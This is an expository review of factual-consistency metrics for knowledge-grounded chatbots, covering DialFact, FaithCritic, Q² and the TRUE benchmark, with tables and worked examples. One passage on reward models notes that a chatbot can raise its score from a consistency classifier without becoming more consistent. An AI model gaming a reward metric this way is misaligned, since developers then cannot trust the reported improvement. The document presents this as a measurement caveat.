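Neither the Conv-FEVER classifier nor the MNLI classifier would make a good filter. The Conv-FEVER classifier accepted nearly every reply. The paper cites its F1 of 88.0 on consistent replies, the best of any classifier tested, but most of the replies were consistent, so a program that accepted all of them would have scored about as well. The MNLI classifier caught most of the inconsistent replies, but only 31.6 percent of the replies it flagged were inconsistent.

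### DialFact and its training set AugWoW

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) put more effort into the test data for *DialFact*, which has 22,245 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as supported, refuted or "not enough information" based on Wikipedia sentences. Workers wrote about half of the replies. Programs produced the rest by negating human replies, swapping names or adjectives, filling in blanked-out words, or having a chatbot write from the wrong passage. For each conversation, Gupta and colleagues kept the four machine-made replies that existing classifiers were least certain about, to make this half hard.

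Gupta and colleagues reserved DialFact for testing and built a separate training set, AugWoW, without human labelling. Its 46,934 supported examples are human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They created 38,895 refuted examples by negation and substitution. A further 40,000 examples either pair a reply with unrelated evidence or come from a chatbot given a random passage. They used a word-overlap threshold to remove small talk from the supported examples. The threshold probably also removed some good paraphrases, leaving the classifier with supported examples that stay close to the source's wording.

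The AugWoW classifier started as one trained on Colloquial, a set of FEVER claims rewritten in a conversational style, and was then trained further. The table gives each classifier's accuracy given the correct evidence. The last column counts refuted and "not enough information" as a single label.

| Training data | Three labels (%) | Two labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 57.6 | 76.2 |
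| Colloquial | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Colloquial, then AugWoW | 69.2 | 80.6 |

Only a third of the test replies are supported, so with two labels, a classifier that rejected every reply would be 66.6 percent accurate. The Dialogue NLI classifier was less accurate than that, so training on conversations evidently does not help much if the premises are facts about the speaker.

The errors also show that a classifier can rely on surface wording, as word-overlap metrics do. One source describes the biathlon as a winter sport that combines cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. A reply claimed that it combines two sports into an event called the cross-country ski race. Three of the six classifiers labelled this reply as supported, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the shared terms. In another case, a reply correctly named a band that the musician Dave Grohl had played in and added that it was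 "not one of his best groups". Four classifiers, including AugWoW, labelled this reply as refuted, apparently because of the word "not".

### FaithCritic: errors that people wrote

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite unsupported Wizard of Wikipedia replies so that the source supported them, rather than altering replies automatically. They told the workers to paraphrase instead of copying. In a check of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4 percent were supported. They trained their classifier, FaithCritic, on 14,000 of the original unsupported replies and about 20,000 supported ones, which were either rewrites or originals that had needed no correction.

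FaithCritic classified 86.5 percent of its own test set correctly. The same network reached 81.6 percent when trained on MNLI, without any dialogue data, and 30.9 percent when trained on Dialogue NLI. FaithCritic also transferred to BEGIN better than either of the other two.

A harder test is whether the classifier's error counts match human raters' counts on new chatbots. Dziri and colleagues report both sets of figures for versions of the language model T5, although the human figures come from samples of 200 replies.

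| Chatbot | Trained on | Unsupported according to FaithCritic (%) | Unsupported according to raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5 | 55.8 |
| T5 with loss truncation | Wizard of Wikipedia | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Loss truncation and InfoNCE are training methods meant to reduce unsupported content. FaithCritic correctly shows that training on the rewrites helped, but it misses most of the remaining errors. A likely reason is that it relies on style. In one original reply, the human speaker claims to "absolutely love to surf". In the rewrite, the speaker explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf. A classifier can separate many such pairs by style alone, and a chatbot trained on the rewrites adopts the style of the supported examples even when it gets a fact wrong.

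### Small talk and first-person statements

Ordinary NLI is too strict for some casual replies. In one example from Santhanam and colleagues, a reply repeats the source's list of things people serve with pecan pie and adds "I love Pecan pie". The annotators labeled the reply consistent, but all four of the general NLI and fact-checking classifiers labeled it "not enough info", which is correct as NLI because the source doesn't mention the speaker's tastes. Across the test replies, these classifiers gave that label 58 percent of the time.

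One response is to remove small talk before scoring. Santhanam and colleagues had people do this, but it is difficult to automate. Gupta and colleagues tried to detect replies without verifiable content by combining word overlap with the neutral probability from a Dialogue NLI classifier. Their method classified 82.8 percent of replies correctly, compared with 88 percent if they had labeled every reply verifiable.

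Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, changed the classifier and the score instead. They wrote ten phrases that should not affect a consistency label, added a random one to each example in an NLI dataset, and kept the original labels. Training on these examples teaches the classifier to ignore such phrases. They also replaced the entailment probability e with e − c, where c is the contradiction probability, and averaged the scores from 15 runs of the classifier with parts of the network randomly switched off.

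Subtracting c from e helps separate neutral replies from contradictory ones. Suppose a harmless reply with a personal remark gets e = 0.05, n = 0.93 and c = 0.02, while a reply that misstates the source gets e = 0.06, n = 0.04 and c = 0.90. The false reply scores slightly higher on e alone, but on e − c the harmless reply scores 0.03 and the false one −0.84. In real data, Steen and colleagues found that almost all consistent replies with a low e were neutral, and nearly all replies the classifier labelled as contradictions were inconsistent.

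With all three changes, ROC AUC rose from 81.8 to 92.5 percent on DialFact and from 79.8 to 89.4 percent on Honovich and colleagues' replies. The new score accounted for more of the gain than the added phrases did. On the second dataset, use of the pronoun "I" had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but a clear negative correlation with the original classifier's scores (−0.32). The changes weakened the correlation with the classifier's scores to −0.19, so some of the bias remained.

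A drawback of the e − c score is that an invented fact also scores near zero if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, because it counts as neutral. Training on the phrases can help the classifier recognize harmless additions, but ten phrases cannot cover everything people say in conversation.

Dziri and colleagues disagree that personal remarks are harmless. The speaker in FaithDial is a bot, so if it claims to love surfing, it has made that up. On that view, the strict classifier is right about "I love Pecan pie" and the annotators were too lenient. A developer has to decide whether such remarks are acceptable before choosing a classifier, because the training labels already reflect a decision about them.

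### Synthetic errors and a chatbot's own errors

A program can generate hundreds of thousands of errors with little effort, but they may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make. Random pairs make up 43 percent of Conv-FEVER's inconsistent examples, and most of them are easy to recognize because the topic changes. A chatbot given the right passage seldom goes that far off topic. Its errors are more like the reversal in the French cuisine reply, and none of Conv-FEVER's three methods is designed to produce that kind of error.

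This could explain why the Conv-FEVER classifier caught only 4.6 percent of GPT-2's errors, but the examples of consistent replies in its training data may matter just as much. Santhanam and colleagues assumed that the human replies were consistent with their sources, but most human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are not. A classifier trained on them as consistent examples learns to accept replies that add information missing from the source. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

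Synthetic data can still be useful. AugWoW raised three-label accuracy on the replies people wrote for DialFact from 64.7 to 74.2 percent. On the machine-generated replies, which Gupta and colleagues selected for difficulty, accuracy rose only from 61.3 to 63.9 percent. Further training on human-labelled examples can correct some of the errors a classifier learns from synthetic ones. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* trained a classifier first on random pairs, negations and entity swaps, and then on labelled replies from Santhanam and colleagues, DialFact and BEGIN.

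That project also used labelled data from the same three sources to train the reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. A chatbot can learn to get higher scores from such a classifier without becoming more consistent, so a higher score on a closely related metric is weak evidence of improvement. In this case, human ratings roughly supported the result. For one GPT-2 model on Wizard of Wikipedia, the metric rose from 40.2 to 44.4, and the share of replies that raters judged factually correct rose from 65 to 69 percent, on a sample of 100.

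### Use in 2025 and 2026

These resources remain in use. *MoCoRP* (2025), which concerns chatbots with personas, describes Dialogue NLI as a dataset for improving the consistency of dialogue models, which is why Welleck and colleagues made it. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) uses DialFact to test a system that rewrites chatty claims in plainer language before checking them. Pronouns are a common obstacle, as 42.1 percent of DialFact's claims contain at least one. Giving the AugWoW classifier the previous two turns helped only slightly, raising its accuracy from 68.1 to 69.2 percent.

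*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) introduces CoDe, a method intended to keep chatbots close to a source's facts without making them sound like the source. CoDe combines the word probabilities a model produces with the source and without it. Yang, Si and Lin measured consistency using FaithCritic's average entailment score, a language model trained as a judge (HalluJudge), and a learned similarity metric that compares the reply's words with the source's. They reported BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE separately, as measures of overall quality.

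On the FaithDial test set, they compared eleven decoding methods using the same Llama 2 model. FaithCritic's scores ranged from 21.8 to 32.4 and the judge's from 75.3 to 90.8, but the two ranked the methods in nearly the same order (the published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.96). The similarity metric's order matched the judge's except for a tie at the top. All three might simply favour wording close to the source, but one comparison suggests that they don't just reward direct copying. CoDe and a rival method, CAD, had almost equal scores on all three, although CAD copied more of the source directly.

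FaithCritic and the judge agree less when comparing different chatbots. With ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, Llama 2 scored higher than Mistral 7B on FaithCritic (28.5 to 21.8), but Mistral scored higher with the judge (89.8 to 86.9). Chatbots differ in how many friendly remarks and outside facts they add, and a classifier trained on FaithDial's strict rule may penalise these more heavily than the judge does. A FaithCritic score of 28.5 therefore does not mean that 71.5 percent of a chatbot's replies are wrong.

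## Q²: checking a reply by asking questions of its source

An entailment classifier returns one label for a whole reply, even if the reply contains a correct fact, a wrong one and a personal remark. Question-based metrics split the reply into pieces and check each one.

The idea comes from research on news summaries. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a metric based on the premise that a question about a consistent summary should have the same answer in the summary and the article. One model generates questions from the summary, another answers them from each text, and token F1 compares the two answers. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, while the best overlap metric had 0.30. On XSUM, where summaries reword their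 articles much more, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13.

Honovich and colleagues applied the method to chatbots. Their metric, Q², adds an NLI model to compare the answers, so a correct answer can still count when it is worded differently.

### From a reply to a score

Q² computes its score from the reply and the source text in six steps:

1. The language-processing program spaCy marks every name and noun phrase in the reply.
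2. For each marked phrase, the language model T5 generates five questions that the phrase should answer.
3. A question-answering model, ALBERT, answers each question from the reply itself. Q² discards the question unless the answer is exactly the marked phrase. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", because opinions need no support from the source. For each phrase, it keeps the highest-ranked question that remains.
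4. ALBERT answers the remaining questions from the source. It can also return no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers to each question and gives the question a score between 0 and 1.
6. The reply's score is the average over its questions, and a chatbot's score is the average over its replies.

The rules for step 5 are as follows.

| Comparison of the two answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical wording | 1 |
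| Different wording, NLI label "entailment" | 1 |
| Different wording, NLI label "neutral" | Token F1 between the answers |
| Different wording, NLI label "contradiction" | 0 |
| No answer in the source | 0 |

Q² uses the NLI model to match answers such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", which have the same meaning but a token F1 of 0. A bare phrase gives an NLI model little context, so Q² puts the question before each answer. Here, the premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles", and the hypothesis is the same question followed by "LA".

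A dodecaDialogue reply about giant pandas illustrates each step. The source was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the reply included "they are reliant on vulnerable species". spaCy marks "vulnerable species", and T5 generates the question "What are they reliant on?" ALBERT answers "vulnerable species" from the reply, which matches the marked phrase, so Q² keeps the question. ALBERT answers "conservation" from the source. Because the wording differs, the NLI model compares the two answers, and the question scores 0. A neutral label would also have led to 0, because the answers share no words. If this is the only question left, the reply scores 0.

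Word overlap scores the incorrect panda claim higher than its correction. The claim has a token F1 of 0.40 with the source, but the corrected version, "they are reliant on conservation", would have only 0.29, because the wrong phrase supplies two matching words and the right one supplies only one.

In the reply that called coffee "very acidic", T5 turns the phrase "coffee" into the question "What is very acidic?" The source describes coffee as slightly acidic, so ALBERT finds no answer there and the question scores 0. The rest of the reply, about coffee's stimulating effects, is correct. One question from that part with a score of 1 would bring the average to 0.5, and two would bring it to 0.67. The same error therefore lowers the average less in a reply with more correct phrases.

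If no question remains after step 3, Q² instead runs the NLI model on the whole reply and the source, and scores the reply 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

### The labelled replies

Honovich and colleagues ran two chatbots, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, on conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Three of the researchers read the replies until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones from each chatbot. They then labelled the other chatbot's replies in the same contexts, which brought the total to 1,088 replies in 544 contexts. They seldom disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.853).

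The test replies are cleaner than those in ordinary use because the annotators picked inconsistent replies that were clear and coherent, favouring challenging ones, and skipped consistent replies that were only small talk. The share of inconsistent replies, about 42 percent, is therefore not a typical error rate. Length does not distinguish the two groups, since inconsistent replies averaged 15.8 tokens and consistent ones 15.1.

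As a basic check, Honovich and colleagues also replaced the source with a sentence from another turn of the same conversation. ALBERT then found no answer to 91 percent of the questions, and the average Q² score fell to 0.02. The score fell to 0 when the sentence came from a different conversation. These drops show that Q² depends on the source, but an unrelated source is much easier to detect than a wrong adverb.

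### Accuracy on single replies

The reply-level test used the 600 replies that the annotators had picked. Half of them were consistent, so guessing would be right half the time. A reply counted as consistent if it scored above 0.5.

| Metric | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent replies caught (%) | Consistent replies accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3 | 86.7 | 67.9 |
| Q² without NLI | 73.1 | 91.0 | 55.2 |
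| NLI alone | 65.3 | 83.7 | 46.8 |

Q² without NLI compares the answers by token F1, as QAGS does. Adding the NLI model made Q² accept many more consistent replies and a few more inconsistent ones. Honovich and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrarily, but they also plotted precision and recall across the range of cut-offs. Both versions of Q² did better throughout than word overlap, BLEU, BERTScore and NLI alone.

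An accuracy of 77.3 percent is still low for a filter. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies and 100 of them are inconsistent. At the rates in the table, Q² would block 87 of the inconsistent replies and 289 of the 900 consistent ones, so more than three-quarters of the blocked replies would be consistent.

One reason for these false alarms is that a chat reply yields few questions. The 150 consistent replies from dodecaDialogue produced 341 questions, or about 2.3 each, and ALBERT found no answer in the source for 15 percent of them. In a reply with two questions, one such mistake lowers the average to 0.5, which fails. A single sentence of chat rarely yields even five good questions, while QAGS uses 20 per summary. When Wang and colleagues cut that to five, the correlation on CNN and Daily Mail summaries dropped from 0.55 to 0.42.

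The reported accuracy for NLI alone may be too low. Honovich and colleagues describe this baseline as using the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, the usual order. But the instructions in their code repository, orhonovich's *q-squared*, reverse the two, as does the paper's description of the fallback. If the published figure comes from the reversed order, the classifier penalised correct replies for leaving out details of the source, which would help explain why it accepted so few of them. The classifier was also trained only on the image captions in SNLI. The comparison is therefore between Q² and a weak use of NLI, and a better classifier could close some of the gap.

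### Ranking chatbots

For the system-level test, Honovich and colleagues used the 244 contexts in which one chatbot's reply was consistent and the other's was not. They simulated five chatbots with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent inconsistent replies, drawing 350 contexts with replacement for each. They computed the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the chatbots and the true ranking, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

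| Metric | Average correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Q² without NLI | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1 |
| NLI alone | 0.92 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Word overlap with the source | 0.88 | 0.50 to 1 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.40 to 1 |
| BLEU | 0.31 | −0.70 to 1 |

Q² rarely did worse than swapping two neighbours in the ranking of five chatbots, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Word overlap ranked the chatbots tolerably well, although the lower end of its interval corresponds to a badly scrambled order. Every interval reaches 1, so the test does not clearly separate most of the metrics. Removing NLI from Q² hardly changed its result on this test, but lowered its accuracy on single replies by four percentage points. The extra models mainly help with single replies, where errors cannot average out.

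BLEU did poorly partly because of how the simulation mixed the two real chatbots. The published counts imply that in 166 of the 244 contexts, the consistent reply came from dodecaDialogue and the inconsistent one from MemNet. A simulated chatbot with more inconsistent replies therefore tended to contain more of MemNet's replies, which have higher BLEU scores even when they are inconsistent.

Honovich and colleagues also scored 150 random replies from each of the two real chatbots, dodecaDialogue and MemNet. In the labelled contexts, dodecaDialogue had been more reliable. Q² gave it the higher score (0.50 to 0.45), as did NLI alone (0.57 to 0.54). Every metric without an NLI model gave the higher score to MemNet, which copied more. These were Q² without NLI (0.39 to 0.35), word overlap, BERTScore and BLEU. Comparing only two chatbots is a weak test, and most of the margins are small.

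The labelled replies point the same way. Without NLI, the average Q² score was 0.66 for MemNet's consistent replies and 0.52 for dodecaDialogue's, although the annotators had judged all of them consistent. With NLI, the averages were 0.76 and 0.70. The NLI model thus removed more than half of MemNet's advantage, most of which probably came from copying. (The BEGIN benchmark tests Q² on paraphrased replies directly.)

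Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar pattern in summaries, where a more sophisticated comparison than token F1 was useful mainly when the wording differed. They labelled pairs of answers by hand and tested how accurately token F1 and LERC, a model trained to compare answers, identified pairs with the same meaning. When one answer came from a machine-written summary and the other from its article, which such summaries largely copy, token F1 was right on 91.0 percent of pairs and LERC on 88.5 percent. When the answers came from a machine-written summary and a human-written one, token F1 fell to 79.5 percent, while LERC was right on 88.0 percent.

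Even a better comparison of answers may not improve the metric as a whole. Deutsch and Roth tried a version of one metric that skipped the comparison and gave full credit whenever a question had an answer. It agreed with human ratings of single summaries about as well as the version with LERC. In Q² too, much of the difference between consistent and inconsistent replies seems to appear before any answers are compared. ALBERT found no answer for 55 percent of the questions from dodecaDialogue's inconsistent replies and 62 percent of those from MemNet's, compared with 15 and 10 percent for the consistent replies.

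### Smaller models and running time

Honovich and colleagues replaced T5 and ALBERT, one at a time, with smaller versions, and the average system-level correlation stayed between 0.97 and 0.98. That correlation also barely differs between Q² and its version without NLI, so the result is only mild evidence that model size does not matter. The scores changed more. The gap between dodecaDialogue's consistent and inconsistent replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with the smaller T5 and to 0.42 with the smaller ALBERT. The *TRUE* comparison later used a larger Q² built on an 11-billion-parameter model.

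Generating five questions per phrase instead of one has a modest benefit, because another question can be used if the first fails the filter. With only one question per phrase, the share of MemNet's inconsistent replies with no valid question rose from 5 to 15 percent.

All this makes Q² slow. Scoring 150 replies on four processors took 1.5 to 2 hours, or 36 to 48 seconds per reply.

### Topical-Chat and Dialogue NLI

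The other two tests used labels from earlier projects. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, had collected ratings of replies to 60 Topical-Chat conversations. One rating, "Uses Knowledge", scored how well the reply used the fact supplied for it as 0 or 1. Honovich and colleagues dropped the original human replies and eight conversations with no fact in use. This left 260 replies, five per conversation: four from one neural network with different settings and one newly written by a person.

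Q² had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 and a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, which fell to 0.39 and 0.41 without NLI. METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms and compares the reply with a reference reply, had 0.39 and 0.33. The entry for USR, Mehri and Eskenazi's own metric, was 0.45 and 0.32, but these figures come from different versions of it, and the version with the Spearman correlation of 0.45 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22. The figures for USR and METEOR cover all 60 conversations, not only the 52 used for Q². Q²'s lead of 0.01 in Spearman correlation is therefore no evidence that it ranks the replies better than that version of USR, though its lead in Pearson correlation is large.

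Using a fact also differs from being consistent with it, because a reply can ignore the fact without contradicting it or inventing anything. The new human replies had an average rating of 0.96, while the network's averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, so a metric could get part of its correlation by scoring well-written human replies higher. For this test, Honovich and colleagues did not report word overlap with the source, the simplest alternative, so the results do not show whether Q² improves on it.

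In the Dialogue NLI test, the source was a persona sentence or an earlier message. Honovich and colleagues turned off the filter for personal questions, because the dataset is about personal facts, and counted neutral pairs as inconsistent. Q² classified 74.5 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.4 percent for NLI alone. Neither was trained on the dataset. The best model that Welleck and colleagues trained on it reached 92.5 percent, choosing among three labels instead of two. When labelled examples are available, training on them helps more than generating questions. Q² needed a cut-off of 0.1 here, tuned on separate examples, so a developer cannot assume that 0.5 will suit a new kind of conversation.

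### Small talk, pronouns and the neutral rule

Q² can mistake small talk for a factual claim. In a conversation about the colour purple, dodecaDialogue replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The source describes purple as intermediate between blue and red, so the factual part is correct. But one of the two valid questions was "What is purple?", and the answer from the reply was "my favorite color". The filter for personal remarks missed this because it checks the wording of the question, and "my" is in the answer.

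The outcome depends on the rule for neutral answers. Suppose that ALBERT's answer from the source is "a color intermediate between blue and red" and that the other question scores 1. If the NLI model labels the pair of answers a contradiction, the first question scores 0 and the reply fails with an average of 0.5. If the label is neutral, the first question scores the token F1 of the two answers, which is 0.2 because they share the word "color", and the reply passes with an average of 0.6. Q² therefore still uses word overlap, and in a case like this, a single shared word can decide whether the reply passes.

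Other questions fail because of unresolved pronouns. One reply began "he won an album of his own", and neither the reply nor a question generated from it identified "he". The panda question also contained a pronoun, but its referent was clear because the source was a single sentence about one animal. In preliminary experiments, Honovich and colleagues added a step that replaced pronouns with the names they referred to, and more replies then produced valid questions.

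Q² produced no valid question for about 20 percent of the randomly chosen replies, compared with 6 to 8 percent of the selected ones, so in ordinary use the fallback would score roughly one reply in five. The fallback applies the same NLI model to the whole reply, a method that was right only 65.3 percent of the time on the selected replies. A greeting would probably get a neutral label and a score of 0.5, which fails at the cut-off used in the tests. Accuracy on a chatbot's full output is therefore likely to be lower than the reported 77.3 percent.

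Paraphrase can also cause trouble. The source on French cuisine supports the reply "Italian cooking left a deep mark on what the French ate back then". A question about "Italian cooking" could score well, because the NLI model can match the phrase to "Italian cuisine". But the source has no phrase that matches "a deep mark", because it expresses the idea with the verb "influenced". If "a deep mark" is the expected answer to a question, ALBERT would probably return no answer, and a correct reply would lose half its score or more.

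### Whether the questions explain the score

Honovich and colleagues present interpretability as a major advantage of Q². A developer can read the questions and both sets of answers to see which part of a reply caused a low score. This works well for the panda reply but not for the coffee reply. There, the wrong word, "very", ends up in the question, and the phrase that scores 0 is "coffee", which is correct.

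Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that this is common in news summaries. They tested two question-based metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval, on summaries in which people had marked the incorrect words. A trivial baseline that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the article located the errors better than either metric on all three sets of summaries. On one set, 93 percent of the questions that QAFactEval generated from faulty summaries repeated some invented material. On another, QAFactEval classified 93 percent of accurate phrases as accurate when the question contained no error, but only 65 percent when the question repeated invented material.

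When a question repeats an error from the reply, the score for the whole text does not suffer, because this happens only in texts that deserve a low score anyway. The repetition may even help. spaCy marks names and noun phrases, so no question has the wrong adverb, "very", as its answer. The coffee question catches the error only because the adverb appears in the question itself. Kamoi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the wrong words in their summaries were outside names and noun phrases.

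Negation is a particular risk for question-based metrics, as it is for overlap metrics. Wang and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which differs only by the word "not". A question such as "Where am I writing my paper?" could have the answer "Vancouver" in both, and the metric would then miss the difference.

Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and QAFactEval located errors no better with these than with its own questions. Long questions tended to repeat the summary's errors, while short ones could have several correct answers in the article. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead, arguing that answering a question that contains nearly the whole sentence is already a weak form of entailment test. Q² did better than NLI alone, which is evidence against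 that recommendation, but only weak evidence if the NLI model received the source and the reply in the wrong order.

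## The TRUE comparison: twelve metrics on eleven datasets

Honovich and colleagues first tested Q² on replies they had labelled themselves, comparing it with a classifier trained only on image captions. *TRUE* (2022) is a much broader test with a stronger classifier. Three of the six creators of Q² (Or Honovich, Roee Aharoni and Idan Szpektor) also worked on *TRUE*, so it is not an independent check on Q². The team rebuilt Q² on T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, and trained an entailment classifier on the same model. For most of the other metrics, they used the versions released by the developers.

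### One label per text

The eleven datasets are five sets of news summaries, three sets of chatbot replies, two fact-checking collections (FEVER and VitaminC) and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. Their original labels were incompatible, so TRUE reduces every example to a source, a text and a yes-or-no label for the whole text. In one summary dataset, experts rated consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. In another, annotators judged each sentence, and a summary counts as inconsistent if any of its sentences is. In DialFact, only replies labeled "supported" count as consistent.

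The conversion suits PAWS least, because a sentence that repeats half of its source is consistent with it but is not a paraphrase. TRUE includes PAWS anyway because the two sentences in a non-paraphrase pair usually contradict each other.

Earlier comparisons had mostly reported system-level correlations, which do not show a developer how well a metric will accept or reject a single text. *TRUE* instead reports ROC AUC on single texts. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows comparison between metrics that use different scales.

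However, ROC AUC doesn't show how to choose a good cut-off. Where a dataset had a separate test set, the team chose a cut-off on the development data and measured accuracy on the test data. On DialFact, Q² had a test ROC AUC of 85.0 percent and classified 78.1 percent of replies correctly. Each dataset had its own cut-off, so these figures don't show whether one cut-off would work for several chatbots.

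### How the learned similarity metrics work

BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore were designed to recognise the same meaning in different words, which BLEU can miss. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network such as BERT converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. For each token in the reply, the program finds the source token whose vector is most similar, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. Precision is the average of these best matches:

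P = (1/|r|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ)

Here, rᵢ is a token of the reply and sⱼ is a token of the source. If the best matches for a three-token reply score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, P is their mean, 0.75. Recall averages the best match for each token of the source instead. *TRUE* uses only precision, so leaving out source content does not lower a reply's score.

This formula does not check who did what to whom. In the reversed reply about French cuisine, almost every word also appears in the source. The vectors for "French" will differ somewhat because the contexts differ, but the match is probably still close.

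Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT to output a quality rating directly. Human ratings were scarce, so they first made 6.5 million altered copies of Wikipedia passages by filling in blanks, translating passages into another language and back, and dropping words. From each original and its copy, the model learned to predict the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, the output of an entailment classifier, and a few other signals. They then trained it on human ratings, mostly of machine translations. Because BLEURT learned to predict BLEU and ROUGE, it may inherit some of the bias of word overlap. It may also score a chat reply lower for using only part of its source, because a translation has to convey everything in the reference.

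Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, measure how likely the language model BART would be to write the reply after reading the source. The score adds up the log-probability of each token y, given the source x and the tokens before it:

BARTScore = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the log-probabilities sum to −1.02. If BART gives the last token a probability of 0.01 instead, the sum drops to −4.93. An invented name should lower the score this way, but an unusual, correct choice of words could too. The version in *TRUE* had extra training on news summaries and on 30,000 paraphrases, which should reduce the penalty for rewording.

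### FactCC and SummaC

FactCC is a BERT classifier for news summaries, trained on a million automatically generated examples, half consistent and half inconsistent. Some of the rules that generated these examples preserve meaning (e.g. paraphrasing), and others change it (e.g. negation). Santhanam and colleagues used a similar method for Conv-FEVER.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, changed how the entailment classifier receives the text. NLI training data mostly consists of single sentences, and classifiers trained on it did badly when given a whole article and a whole summary. In one of their examples, a classifier put the probability that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although the last summary sentence had no support. They then ran the same classifier on every pair of sentences and got these entailment probabilities:

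| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, the best support for the corresponding summary sentence. These values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean, 0.67, is the score. The low third value shows which sentence lacks support. A second version sorts all the values in each column into 50 bins and feeds them to a small trained layer. The simpler version did better in *TRUE*, and the figures below refer to it.

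If the source and the reply are each one sentence long, the table has a single cell and SummaC is just an entailment classifier. Splitting the reply into sentences can still help when it combines a fact with a personal remark, because the fact keeps its own high score. However, SummaC cannot combine evidence from two source sentences, because the score in each cell is based on only one.

The results also include QuestEval and CTC. QuestEval generates questions from both the source and the text, so it also measures whether the text covers the source's important content. CTC, which was trained on hallucinated tokens generated by a BART model, labels each token as supported or unsupported. It appears in an appendix as a thirteenth metric because the team learned of it only after the paper had been accepted.

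### Results on dialogue and on everything else

The first column of figures is the average ROC AUC over nine datasets. *TRUE* leaves FEVER and VitaminC out of this average because SummaC's classifier was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. *TRUE* gives no average for dialogue alone, so the last column is a new calculation, the plain mean of the three columns before it.

| Metric | Nine datasets | BEGIN | Q² replies | DialFact | Dialogue mean |
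|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 80.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| CTC | 79.4 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 83.5 | 82.2 |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 84.1 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| Large NLI model | 81.5 | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| BLEURT | 71.4 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Token F1 | 63.8 | 86.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 74.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 69.2 | 86.4 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
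| BERTScore | 71.4 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 | 86.3 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 55.3 | 61.1 |

The large NLI model beats token F1 by an average of almost 18 points over nine datasets, but by less than 3 on the three dialogue datasets. The overall gap comes mostly from the other six, where the lead averages 25 points. Four of these six consist of summaries on which token F1 did poorly, in one case scoring below chance (46.2). Token F1 is at a disadvantage when the source is an article of several hundred words, because even a perfect summary contains only a small share of the article's words.

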